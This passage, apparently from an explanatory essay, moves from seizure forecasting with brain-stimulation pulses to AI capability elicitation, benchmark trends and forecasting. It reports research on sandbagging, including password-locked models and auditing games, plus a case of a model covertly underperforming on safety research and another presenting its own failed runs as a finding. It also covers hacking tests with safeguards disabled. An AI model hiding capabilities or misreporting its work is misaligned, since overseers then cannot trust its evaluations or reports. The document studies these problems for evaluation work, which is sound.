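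Forecasts were scored by their improvement over chance, which here equals the share of seizures forecast minus the share of time spent under warning. The average was 0.74 with pulses and 0.54 without. The analysis included only one seizure per patient, so this difference comes from just eight seizures, of which the model forecast seven with pulses and five without.

The timing of the useful signal is puzzling. In the first tenth of a second after a pulse, when a response is easiest to see, forecasts based on variance and autocorrelation were no better than chance. They worked well only with a window four to five seconds after the first pulse, which Laiou and colleagues found after trying several others. The signal may be a lasting after-effect of stimulation, or that window may just have happened to work best for these eight seizures.

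The advantage appeared with the one or five electrodes that responded most strongly, but with all electrodes both methods scored 0.34. In a simulation of real-time use, which was possible for five patients, pulses scored 0.59 and passive recordings 0.34. Three team members have applied for a related patent.

### Why the advantage differs so much

Pulses did better than passive statistics in all three comparisons, modestly in the drugged mice and by a very large margin in the epileptic rats. The scores can't be compared directly because accuracy and area under the curve are different scales. Still, the two animal studies differ most in their passive statistics, which did nearly as well as the pulse response in the mice but were almost useless in the rats.

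One possible explanation is that the recordings differed. Lepeu and colleagues combined signals from 12 electrodes in the hippocampus and nearby areas, while Chang and colleagues used one electrode on the surface. A pulse can drive activity through the whole network, so even a distant electrode can pick up the network's condition. The brain's own fluctuations may be too weak or too mixed with other signals by the time they reach that electrode. The changes to be detected also differed, since a drug can alter the whole recording for an hour or more, while the changes before a spontaneous seizure may be slight.

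Ten seconds may also be too short for a fair test of passive monitoring. Maturana and colleagues found useful cycles in autocorrelation and variance over hours and days. A passive forecast that tracked those cycles might have done much better in the rats, although their illness may have changed too quickly for stable cycles to be easy to find. None of the three studies compared pulses with a passive method that used both many electrodes and a long history.

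The case for pulses is therefore stronger when a device has few electrodes and must judge the brain's state quickly. The size of the advantage remains very uncertain because the experiments included only eight mice, six rats and eight patients.

The pulses may also detect something specific to neurons. *On brain stimulation in epilepsy* (Trevelyan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which drugs drove animals or brain slices towards seizures. The response to a pulse changed abruptly several hundred seconds before the seizure, when the neurons' branches began to produce prolonged electrical discharges of their own. Recovery therefore slowed suddenly, rather than gradually as expected near a fold. This sudden change could be an excellent warning of a seizure, but it would not support using pulses in lakes or forests.

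Trevelyan and colleagues expect more false alarms in chronic epilepsy. A drug can push the brain steadily towards a seizure, but in a patient the risk rises and falls, so the response may change and then return to normal without a seizure.

### When the pulse starts the seizure

In a final experiment, Lepeu and colleagues gave eight mice enough PTZ to cause seizures and delivered a single pulse every 8 to 12 seconds until a seizure began. Responses to the pulses grew slightly up to ten minutes before the seizure and were 54% larger in the last four minutes. Six of the 18 seizures began with a pulse, while only about two would have begun within a second of one by chance.

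Near the threshold, the test can therefore cause the event it is meant to predict, as the theoretical limit on safe perturbations implies. Five other mice had seizures after a similar dose without pulses, so the drug alone was enough to cause them. The pulses may still have made some seizures happen earlier, but the experiment does not establish how much earlier.

Seizures triggered by test pulses can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. A brain close to the threshold responds strongly to a pulse, and if the next pulse starts a seizure, the forecast counts as correct even though the seizure might not have happened without that pulse. Chang and colleagues found no relationship between the timing of their pulses and the rats' seizures. In the simulations by Carvalho and colleagues, pulses set off isolated spikes shortly before a seizure but did not make the seizure start earlier.

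The risk of triggering a seizure depends on the kind of stimulation. Trevelyan and colleagues consider trains of 20 pulses per second too risky for routine monitoring and prefer single pulses. They also suggest measuring how much of the time a patient's brain is close to the seizure threshold and adapting the stimulation accordingly.

Repeated stimulation can also reduce seizures. Patients with implanted stimulators often have fewer seizures over the following months and years, and Trevelyan and colleagues attribute this mainly to gradual changes in the brain, not to the interruption of individual seizures. A device that tested the brain every few seconds might therefore raise the immediate risk of a seizure while lowering the long-term risk.

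## Drawing out AI capabilities compared with watching benchmark trends

People who test AI models also choose between intervening and reading existing results. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark trend is how models' scores change over successive releases, which anyone can follow from published results. Elicitation is a deliberate attempt to get the best performance a model can give on a task, through prompting, tools or further training.

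The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's ordinary performance and its performance after specialists have tried to draw out its capabilities. If a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks in an ordinary test and 45% after specialists have spent a week on it, the gap is 25 percentage points. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if a company releases a model after weak elicitation, someone may later discover a technique that makes the model far more capable than its safeguards allow for.

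### How a trend is built

One common measure is the task time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. Testers collect tasks, record how long skilled people need for each, and run a model on all of them. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, so they fit a curve such as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's success rate on tasks that take people time t, and β is how steeply that rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour and β = 1 succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, a stricter measure, is therefore 15 minutes. Plotting the horizons of successive models over time on a logarithmic scale gives a trend whose slope determines how long the horizon takes to double.

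A single horizon estimate can have a wide error range. Suppose the model above solved half of 70 one-hour tasks. Because of chance alone, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 62%, and its horizon anywhere from about 37 to 98 minutes. A trend through many models averages out some of this error, but not errors that all the models share, such as those from using tasks that are easier than real work.

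The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a time horizon for hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than that trend implied.

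The research group Epoch AI builds a broader trend by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers rarely test every model on the same benchmarks, so a simple average would favour models that took the easier ones. The index instead estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark from all the scores together, using a curve of the form

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

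where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On mathematics alone, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170. On software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a two-point lead on the overall index doesn't establish which model is better at a particular job.

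### From an ordinary test to a best effort

A tester who wants to know the most a model can do usually starts with the prompt, because changing it takes almost no effort. Wording can matter in unexpected ways. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They consider it fair to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt, because that supplies the ability the tester wants to measure.

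The next step is to give the model tools and a large enough budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. In a hacking test, the model needs software that runs its commands and returns the results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and the security company Irregular tried much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and added a tool that compressed the earlier history so that long attempts would fit in the model's limited context.

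Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 percentage points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

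These results come from hacking tasks, and AISI cautions that METR's work suggests the gains may not continue for all software engineering. AISI also couldn't precisely separate the surrounding tools' contribution to the gain from the models'. Even so, if a tester stops at 2 million tokens, the score may reflect that limit rather than the model's ability.

Repeated attempts are another way to find rare successes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

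1 − (1 − p)^k

A 5% success rate per attempt gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is useful to an attacker who can recognise a success, as a hacker who has broken into a network can, but much less useful to someone who asks for a chemical recipe ten times and can't tell which answer is right.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so a 5% success rate would mean $200 per success. The cost per success should fall as larger budgets produce the first successes, then rise when extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a tester with limited funds, but a determined attacker might spend far more.

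If prompts, tools and repetition aren't enough, testers can fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of the task. They also need a version whose safeguards don't interfere. Most released models have been trained to refuse harmful requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done. Developers can give testers a version without this refusal training, or testers can try to train the refusals away. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing models without such safeguards to estimate the upper limit of the risk.

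The same document suggests matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, using fine-tuning, prompting or more computation. But it acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no clear stopping point.

### Capabilities locked behind a password

Testers normally can't tell how much of the gap they have closed, because they don't know the model's true best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by building models with a gap of known size. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could then measure the hidden performance with the password and try to recover it without the password.

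The hidden capabilities included writing code, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) imitated poor answers from a model with 1 billion.

Fine-tuning worked surprisingly well. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password, but examples from a subject that had never been locked didn't help much.

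Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, they did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password. This is a serious limitation of using demonstrations to test for dangerous capabilities, since a model might one day be better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it.

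Testers without demonstrations can still reward a model for correct answers. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on its 64 best answers and repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never found a correct answer.

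If one in a thousand of the model's answers is correct when training starts, 640 attempts will produce no correct answer more than half the time. The model then has no correct answers to learn from, even though it could solve many of the problems if given the password.

Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock. Their rule for hiding a capability is simple, and Greenblatt and colleagues first trained most of them to be good at the tasks, then trained them to hide that ability. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. They did eventually unlock, but a capability hidden for some other reason might be harder to bring out.

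### Searching for hidden capabilities without knowing where they are

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the problem more realistic by setting two teams against each other. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how they were trained.

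The second team studied transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. When the rules allowed training, they trained each suspect on the same transcript of a stronger model solving a task. The model Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on a set of hacking challenges. The table includes tests that the researchers ran after the game.

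| Training method | Cedar | Oak | Models that hid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of the tested task | Full recovery | Full recovery | Sometimes gained 10 points or more |
| One demonstration of a different task | Strong recovery in most cases | Almost no recovery | Sometimes gained 10 points |
| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |

One demonstration was therefore enough to restore full performance, as it often was in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, but it had to come from the right task. The second team didn't have time to train on the hacking challenges, so they missed Oak. Even with training, they classified only two of the five models correctly.

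Better performance after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything, because models with nothing to hide also improved. The team also chose whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which favours lucky results. Oak gained about 35 percentage points from training but only 13 from the password, so the demonstration must have taught it something new or brought out an ability that even the password did not reveal.

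A tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If one example can raise a model's hacking score by 35 points, anyone with access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) could do the same. The answer matters more to an auditor who suspects that a developer or a model is concealing something.

Training against refusals unlocked password-locked models in some earlier experiments, but it failed in the models Taylor and colleagues tested. Refusals almost disappeared, but performance on most tasks fell. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments often used training examples much closer to the tested tasks. Using a version of a model without refusal training therefore helps remove refusals but may not fix other kinds of underperformance.

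*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password lock meant to be harder to break. Extra training changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers when the password is absent. Without the password or any further training, the researchers partially recovered the hidden capability by writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting it continue. They then compared the model's internal workings with and without those opening words to find which components to alter.

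All these researchers trained their models to underperform. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### A hardened network with the safeguards off

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of what models can do under favourable conditions. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards disabled. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

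| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its simulations before. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both newer models as "Critical" for hacking capability.

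A real attack would probably be harder, because no defenders were active during the test and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The public also doesn't normally get these models with their safeguards disabled. AISI didn't report the same test with safeguards on, so the result shows what the models can do but not how much of that an ordinary test would have missed.

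GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures would have been hard to interpret by themselves, because in a network without a planted route they could mean either that the model was too weak or that no way in existed. The two newer models found a way in, which showed that one existed.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores only four points below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, yet Sol never broke in, while Astra did in every run that finished. When an attack has many steps, a modest improvement on each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. AISI's earlier simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step and couldn't retry, it would finish the attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. Someone who tracked only average performance on single steps might not expect this jump.

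The token budget also affects results in these long attacks. AISI ran many models on The Last Ones and found that they kept making progress as the budget grew, up to the largest budget it tested, which was 100 million tokens for several models. A model that stops partway through an attack might therefore have gotten further with more tokens.

### Similar index scores, different work

Benchmark scores can also hide differences in ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested this with jobs from its own staff, including designing charts, analysing data and planning research. People marked each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the job to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

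Hong and colleagues count a 65% result as a failed task, because someone would still have to find and correct the mistakes. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, a mistake AISI warns human testers against.

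The next round of tests included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index with nearly equal scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, however, Hong (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the hand-graded work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

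Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before the October report because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that a model can do makes it more likely that models will fail all the remaining ones, so the absence of any full success is weaker evidence about AI's usefulness than it seems. The 17-point difference is more informative because both models had the same tasks and graders. But the tasks represent one organisation's work, and its preferences about things like chart design affect the scores.

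The models ranked differently on another set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing poorly at software engineering. Both results could be right. A company choosing a model for a particular job would learn more by testing both models on that job than by comparing their ranks on a general index.

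The hand-graded comparison doesn't fully measure the elicitation gap, because Epoch wanted to know how well models work in practice, not the most that specialists could get out of them. Either model might have scored higher with better prompts or more attempts.

### What trends can do

A benchmark trend can cover far more models than detailed elicitation can, because once someone has built the tasks, running another model on them takes little extra work. AISI uses 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the most capable models released four months earlier.

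This comparison would be much harder if every developer used its own prompts, tools and budgets. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that open models lagged by about seven months on The Last Ones, so the estimate depends on the kind of task. AISI thinks its tests may slightly understate the open models' best performance, because it hadn't tuned its methods for them.

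Specialist work can cost more than running the models. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's network simulations costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, while twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $2,000. Tracking a trend spreads the cost of building a test over many models, whereas elicitation needs new specialist work for each one.

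A trend can also be correct when every score on it is too low. If ordinary testing always revealed half of a model's true time horizon, the doubling time would still be correct. Similarly, natural fluctuations can show the correct trend in recovery rate if noise distorts every estimate equally. The trend becomes misleading if the elicitation gap changes. Suppose ordinary tests reveal half of this year's true horizon but only a quarter of next year's. If the measured horizon doubles three times in that year, the true one doubles four times. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets, which suggests that a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens could cause this kind of underestimate.

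Trends are also harder to interpret when models reach the top of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. A later model can't improve much on these scores, however capable it is. On a test with 50 questions, the difference between 98% and 100% is a single answer. Benchmark designers then need harder tests and a way to connect the new scores with the old ones. Making that connection is one purpose of Epoch's index.

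### How well have forecasts done?

Trends are attractive mainly because they can be extended into the future. Elicitation mainly concerns models that already exist, although researchers have also used fine-tuning to forecast what later models will do. When a trend is used to forecast, small differences in the estimated trend soon become large differences in the forecast. A time horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold in two years, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. AISI moved from the first estimate to the second within three months, and newer models then outperformed both trends.

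AISI was unsure whether those models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Forecasters face that question whenever a new result lies well above the trend line, and they may need to see several more releases to answer it.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Most people underestimated AI progress, and the general public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) made the largest errors. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

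Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be only 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. The shape of the curve relating capability to score exaggerates the error. On the curve Epoch's index uses, an increase in capability that raises a score from 2% to 32% would raise it to about 92% if repeated. A forecaster who expected one such increase when two occurred would therefore miss the score by 60 points.

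This record is evidence against confident forecasts, but it isn't a clean test of extending trends, because the people Todd assessed used their own judgement. Some may have expected less than recent trends implied because they thought progress would slow. AISI's revisions are more direct evidence that a fitted trend can also underestimate progress. Most recent errors have been underestimates, so a safety plan that depends on a forecast should allow for capabilities arriving early, but also for their arriving late.

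### What a failed attempt leaves open

Successful elicitation proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions. If elicitation fails, the model may lack the capability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt, tool, budget or training example. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about prompts, because there could always be one that nobody has tried.

Even with the right method, a few failed attempts can't rule out a low success rate. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, all ten attempts would fail about 90% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and would spend $2,000 if each attempt cost $10.

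More attempts reduce this uncertainty, but they can't correct for a method that never draws out the capability. Testers could learn more from a failure by first trying the same method on a password-locked version of a similar model. If the method recovers a capability they know is there, its failure on the real model is stronger evidence that the capability is absent. If it doesn't, they need a better method. The value of this check depends on how closely the two models resemble each other, and Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be harder to draw out of a model that underperforms because of its own goals than out of a password-locked one.

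## How far the comparison between recovery tests and AI tests holds

Veraart and colleagues diluted cyanobacteria by a known amount and timed their return to a resting density. Someone who elicits a capability from an AI model also perturbs the system, but it is harder to find an equivalent of the resting density or the timed return.

| Part of the test | In the culture | In elicitation |
|---|---|---|
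| Resting state | The density at which growth equals losses | Fixed weights, with nothing to pull them back if they change |
| Push | Removing about 10% of the cells | A new prompt, better tools, more attempts or further training |
| Return | Regrowth over several days | None |
| Outside condition | Light, which the experimenters raise | None in a single test |
| Result | A recovery rate | The best score the testers could get |

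A prompted model returns to its ordinary behaviour as soon as a new conversation starts, because the prompt did not change its weights. Testers therefore learn nothing about the model from the speed of this reset. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and they stay changed until someone trains the model again. For a true recovery test, researchers could fine-tune a model, resume its original training and time how quickly the effect of the fine-tuning wears off. This would measure how strongly the original training restores the model's earlier behaviour, but most testers want to know something else.

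Most elicitation measures a model's current ability rather than its distance from a threshold. If a model scores higher after specialists have worked on it, the new score is a better estimate of what it can do now, but doesn't show how much more training would bring out a further skill. A score is more like the density of the model cyanobacteria, which barely changed as collapse approached, than like their recovery rate.

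Testers of AI models have one large advantage over ecologists because they can copy a model exactly. They can fine-tune a hundred copies, ruin some and still have the original, so they don't have to keep their perturbations small to protect it.

### Benchmarks are tests too

A lake fluctuates whether or not anyone measures it, but a language model produces nothing until someone gives it an input. Testers choose the inputs in a benchmark, so benchmark scores result from an intervention. "Passive" describes the act of reading published scores better than it describes the scores themselves. The closest counterpart to a lake's natural record would be the logs of a model's ordinary use.

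A benchmark gives every model the same questions, just as every dilution removed about the same share of the culture. In this respect, benchmarks resemble the dilutions more closely than elicitation does, because in elicitation specialists change the prompt, tools and training until the score stops rising.

Ecologists remove the slow trend from a record and analyse the fluctuations that remain, whereas people who forecast AI benchmark results keep the trend and treat the scatter around it as error. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) and extrapolates their scores three years ahead, using no quantity that corresponds to a recovery rate.

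Two lessons still carry over, and experiments on AI models directly support both. First, a controlled intervention can reveal what ordinary behaviour does not. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, recovered locked capabilities with a single good demonstration. Second, the result depends on the strength and kind of intervention. Taylor and colleagues' model Oak recovered after a demonstration of the tested task but hardly at all after one of a different task. Similarly, pushing an ecosystem in the wrong direction can miss the slowest part of its recovery.

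### Fine-tuning until a skill appears

Researchers call a skill emergent when benchmark scores for it stay at the level of guessing over a long series of models and then begin to climb. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict where the climb would begin, using only models that still scored no better than guessing.

They placed each model on a scale by its pretraining loss, L, the average penalty for wrongly predicting the next piece of text in its main training. The loss falls as models get larger or train for longer. They described the benchmark score as

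score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it then rises. When they fine-tuned the models on the task, the climb began at a higher loss, which means in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved it further. They fitted this shift with

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. With made-up constants of k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.85, the skill would appear at a loss of 2.09 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and 1.96 after 100. With a five-example prompt and no fine-tuning, it would appear at 1.86.

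Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. These versions scored at or near guessing level on four benchmarks. They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the table, the error is the gap between the predicted and true values of E. The lead is how much more computation went into the first model with the skill than into the most advanced model used to make the prediction.

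| Benchmark | Error | Longest lead | True value inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | 4.3 times | No |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3.9 times | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 1.9 times | Yes |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.064 | 2.3 times | No |

The point estimates were good, but the 90% intervals were too narrow. Only about one in ten such intervals should miss, but two of the four did. The skill appeared later than predicted in one case and earlier in the other.

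Snell and colleagues counted an error of up to 0.1 as a success. That limit is generous, since the 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 differ by 0.1 in loss. The predictions could also be fragile. When the researchers left out the most advanced model used for CommonsenseQA, the error rose from 0.003 to 0.985. For GSM8K, the lead of 3.9 times is based on an early success, even though a later prediction made with more data narrowly failed. By comparison, they note that OpenAI had forecast scores about 1,000 times ahead in computation, though those scores were already rising.

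The result depended on the kind of intervention. On MMLU, giving five worked examples in the prompt instead of none had no meaningful effect on the threshold at which the skill appeared. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains a short string of artificial input and leaves the model's weights alone. But rank-1 LoRA, a very restricted form of fine-tuning that does change the weights, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. Snell and colleagues don't know why. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out an ability that was already there.

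Part of the models' response to fine-tuning was unrelated to the skill, because they also learned which answers were common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common training answer would score 2.6%. Snell and colleagues added a term to their formula to account for this. An ecologist who dilutes a culture doesn't face the same problem, because cells don't learn from being diluted.

The fine-tuning experiment by Snell and colleagues is closer to measuring resilience than to timing a recovery. They needed fewer examples to bring out a skill when a model was closer to showing it unaided. Similarly, Lepeu and colleagues needed less stimulation to start a seizure in mice whose brains were more excitable. In both cases, a system closer to its threshold needed a smaller push to cross it.

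Experiments showed the shrinking, but calling the threshold a tipping point is an analogy. In the formula, the score climbs smoothly from the guessing level once the loss passes E. The model cyanobacteria have a similar threshold in dim light, without a sudden jump or hysteresis. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many skills seem emergent only because answers are scored as simply right or wrong. Snell and colleagues still saw a threshold on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used the probability of the correct answer instead.

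The threshold may also vary between models that are identical except for their random start. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten such training runs at each of several model sizes. The same skill appeared at different points in training, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. These tests used one question at a time, and averaging over a whole benchmark would smooth out some of the differences. Even so, a forecast from one series of models can't show how much another series would differ.

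Later work has extended the method to harder tasks, with less checking of its predictions. Snell and colleagues applied it to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the LLaMA 2 models scored almost nothing. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no such model to test. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the method to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised success rates from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted curves explained 95% and 99% of the variation. Because the curves were fitted to results from these two small models, their close fit is much weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger model would be.

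### Calculating a response from fluctuations

A closer mathematical parallel is the susceptibility of a network, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) define in *Structural Inference* as the change in some measured property per unit of change in the training data. The property might be the loss that depends on one component of the network, and the change might be slightly more legal text or computer code.

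Retraining the network for every possible change would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues instead consider many versions of the network with slightly different weights, and count a version as more likely the lower its loss is. If h is the size of the change in the data, φ the measured property and ΔL the change in loss per unit of h, the susceptibility χ is

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

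The brackets are the average over all the versions, and nβ sets how strongly that average favours low loss. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The result follows because each version's weight in the average is proportional to e^(−nβL). Changing the data slightly multiplies that weight by about 1 − nβhΔL, so versions that do badly on the new data count for less. The average of φ therefore shifts in proportion to the covariance of φ and ΔL.

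The right-hand side contains only fluctuations of the network on its original data. A network with a single adjustable weight w shows why this works. Let its loss be kw²/2, where k is the steepness of the valley, and suppose the change in the data subtracts hw from the loss. The bottom of the valley then moves from 0 to h/k, and the variance of w around the bottom is 1/(nβk). Halving k therefore doubles both the shift and the variance.

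The same link holds for the noisy recovery rule in ecology, where a steady push F moves the resting state by F/λ and the variance is σ²/(2λ). The comparison holds here because the same kind of calculation connects response and fluctuation in both fields. *Patterning* (2026) describes susceptibilities as a form of linear response theory, the physics of how systems react to small influences. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shows that researchers can break the response down to a single token in its context by asking what would happen if that token became slightly more common there.

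Two important differences remain. A change in the training data is a lasting change in conditions, like turning up the lamp a little, whereas a dilution is a brief push. Susceptibility also measures how far the resting state would move, not how long recovery takes. The distinction matters less near a fold. In the fold equation, a small lasting change in r moves the resting state by that change divided by the recovery rate λ, so it has five times the effect at r = 0.01 as at r = 0.25.

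The fluctuations are also artificial. A trained network's weights don't change on their own, so Baker and colleagues used noise to move them while a restraint kept them close to their trained values. They used the results to identify what different parts of a language model with 3 million parameters did. The responses separated the components that continue repeated sequences from those that predict common word combinations, but they don't show how close the model was to learning something new.

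Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested a prediction from such fluctuations. They trained a network to generate 16 by 16 grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the network would learn to make such paths more easily from grids with fewer occupied sites. The researchers then trained new networks on data weighted toward either sparse or dense grids, and the networks given more of the sparse grids did learn faster.

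This is good evidence that fluctuations around one trained network can predict what a real intervention would do to another, though it confirms only the direction of the effect, not its size. It also concerns the choice of training data, so it doesn't show that fluctuations can warn of a threshold. In a second network, which predicted the motion of colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at the same time as the network learned to handle collisions, so the change gave no advance warning.

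### Losses that fluctuate together during training

A network fluctuates by itself while it is training, because each step uses a different small batch of data. Hennick and Corlouer proposed a warning signal based on these fluctuations in a 2026 preprint. They reasoned that a new skill affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should start to rise and fall together before the skill is good enough to notice.

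To calculate the signal, researchers choose a set of test examples and record the loss on each over a sliding window of training steps. They then calculate the covariance of every pair of losses and use it to find the independent patterns in how the losses move. The signal is the variance among the strengths of those patterns. Suppose two examples each have a loss variance of 1. If their losses move independently, both patterns have a strength of 1 and the signal is 0. If the losses have a correlation of 0.9, the strengths are 1.9 and 0.1 and the signal is 0.81, although the total variance is still 2.

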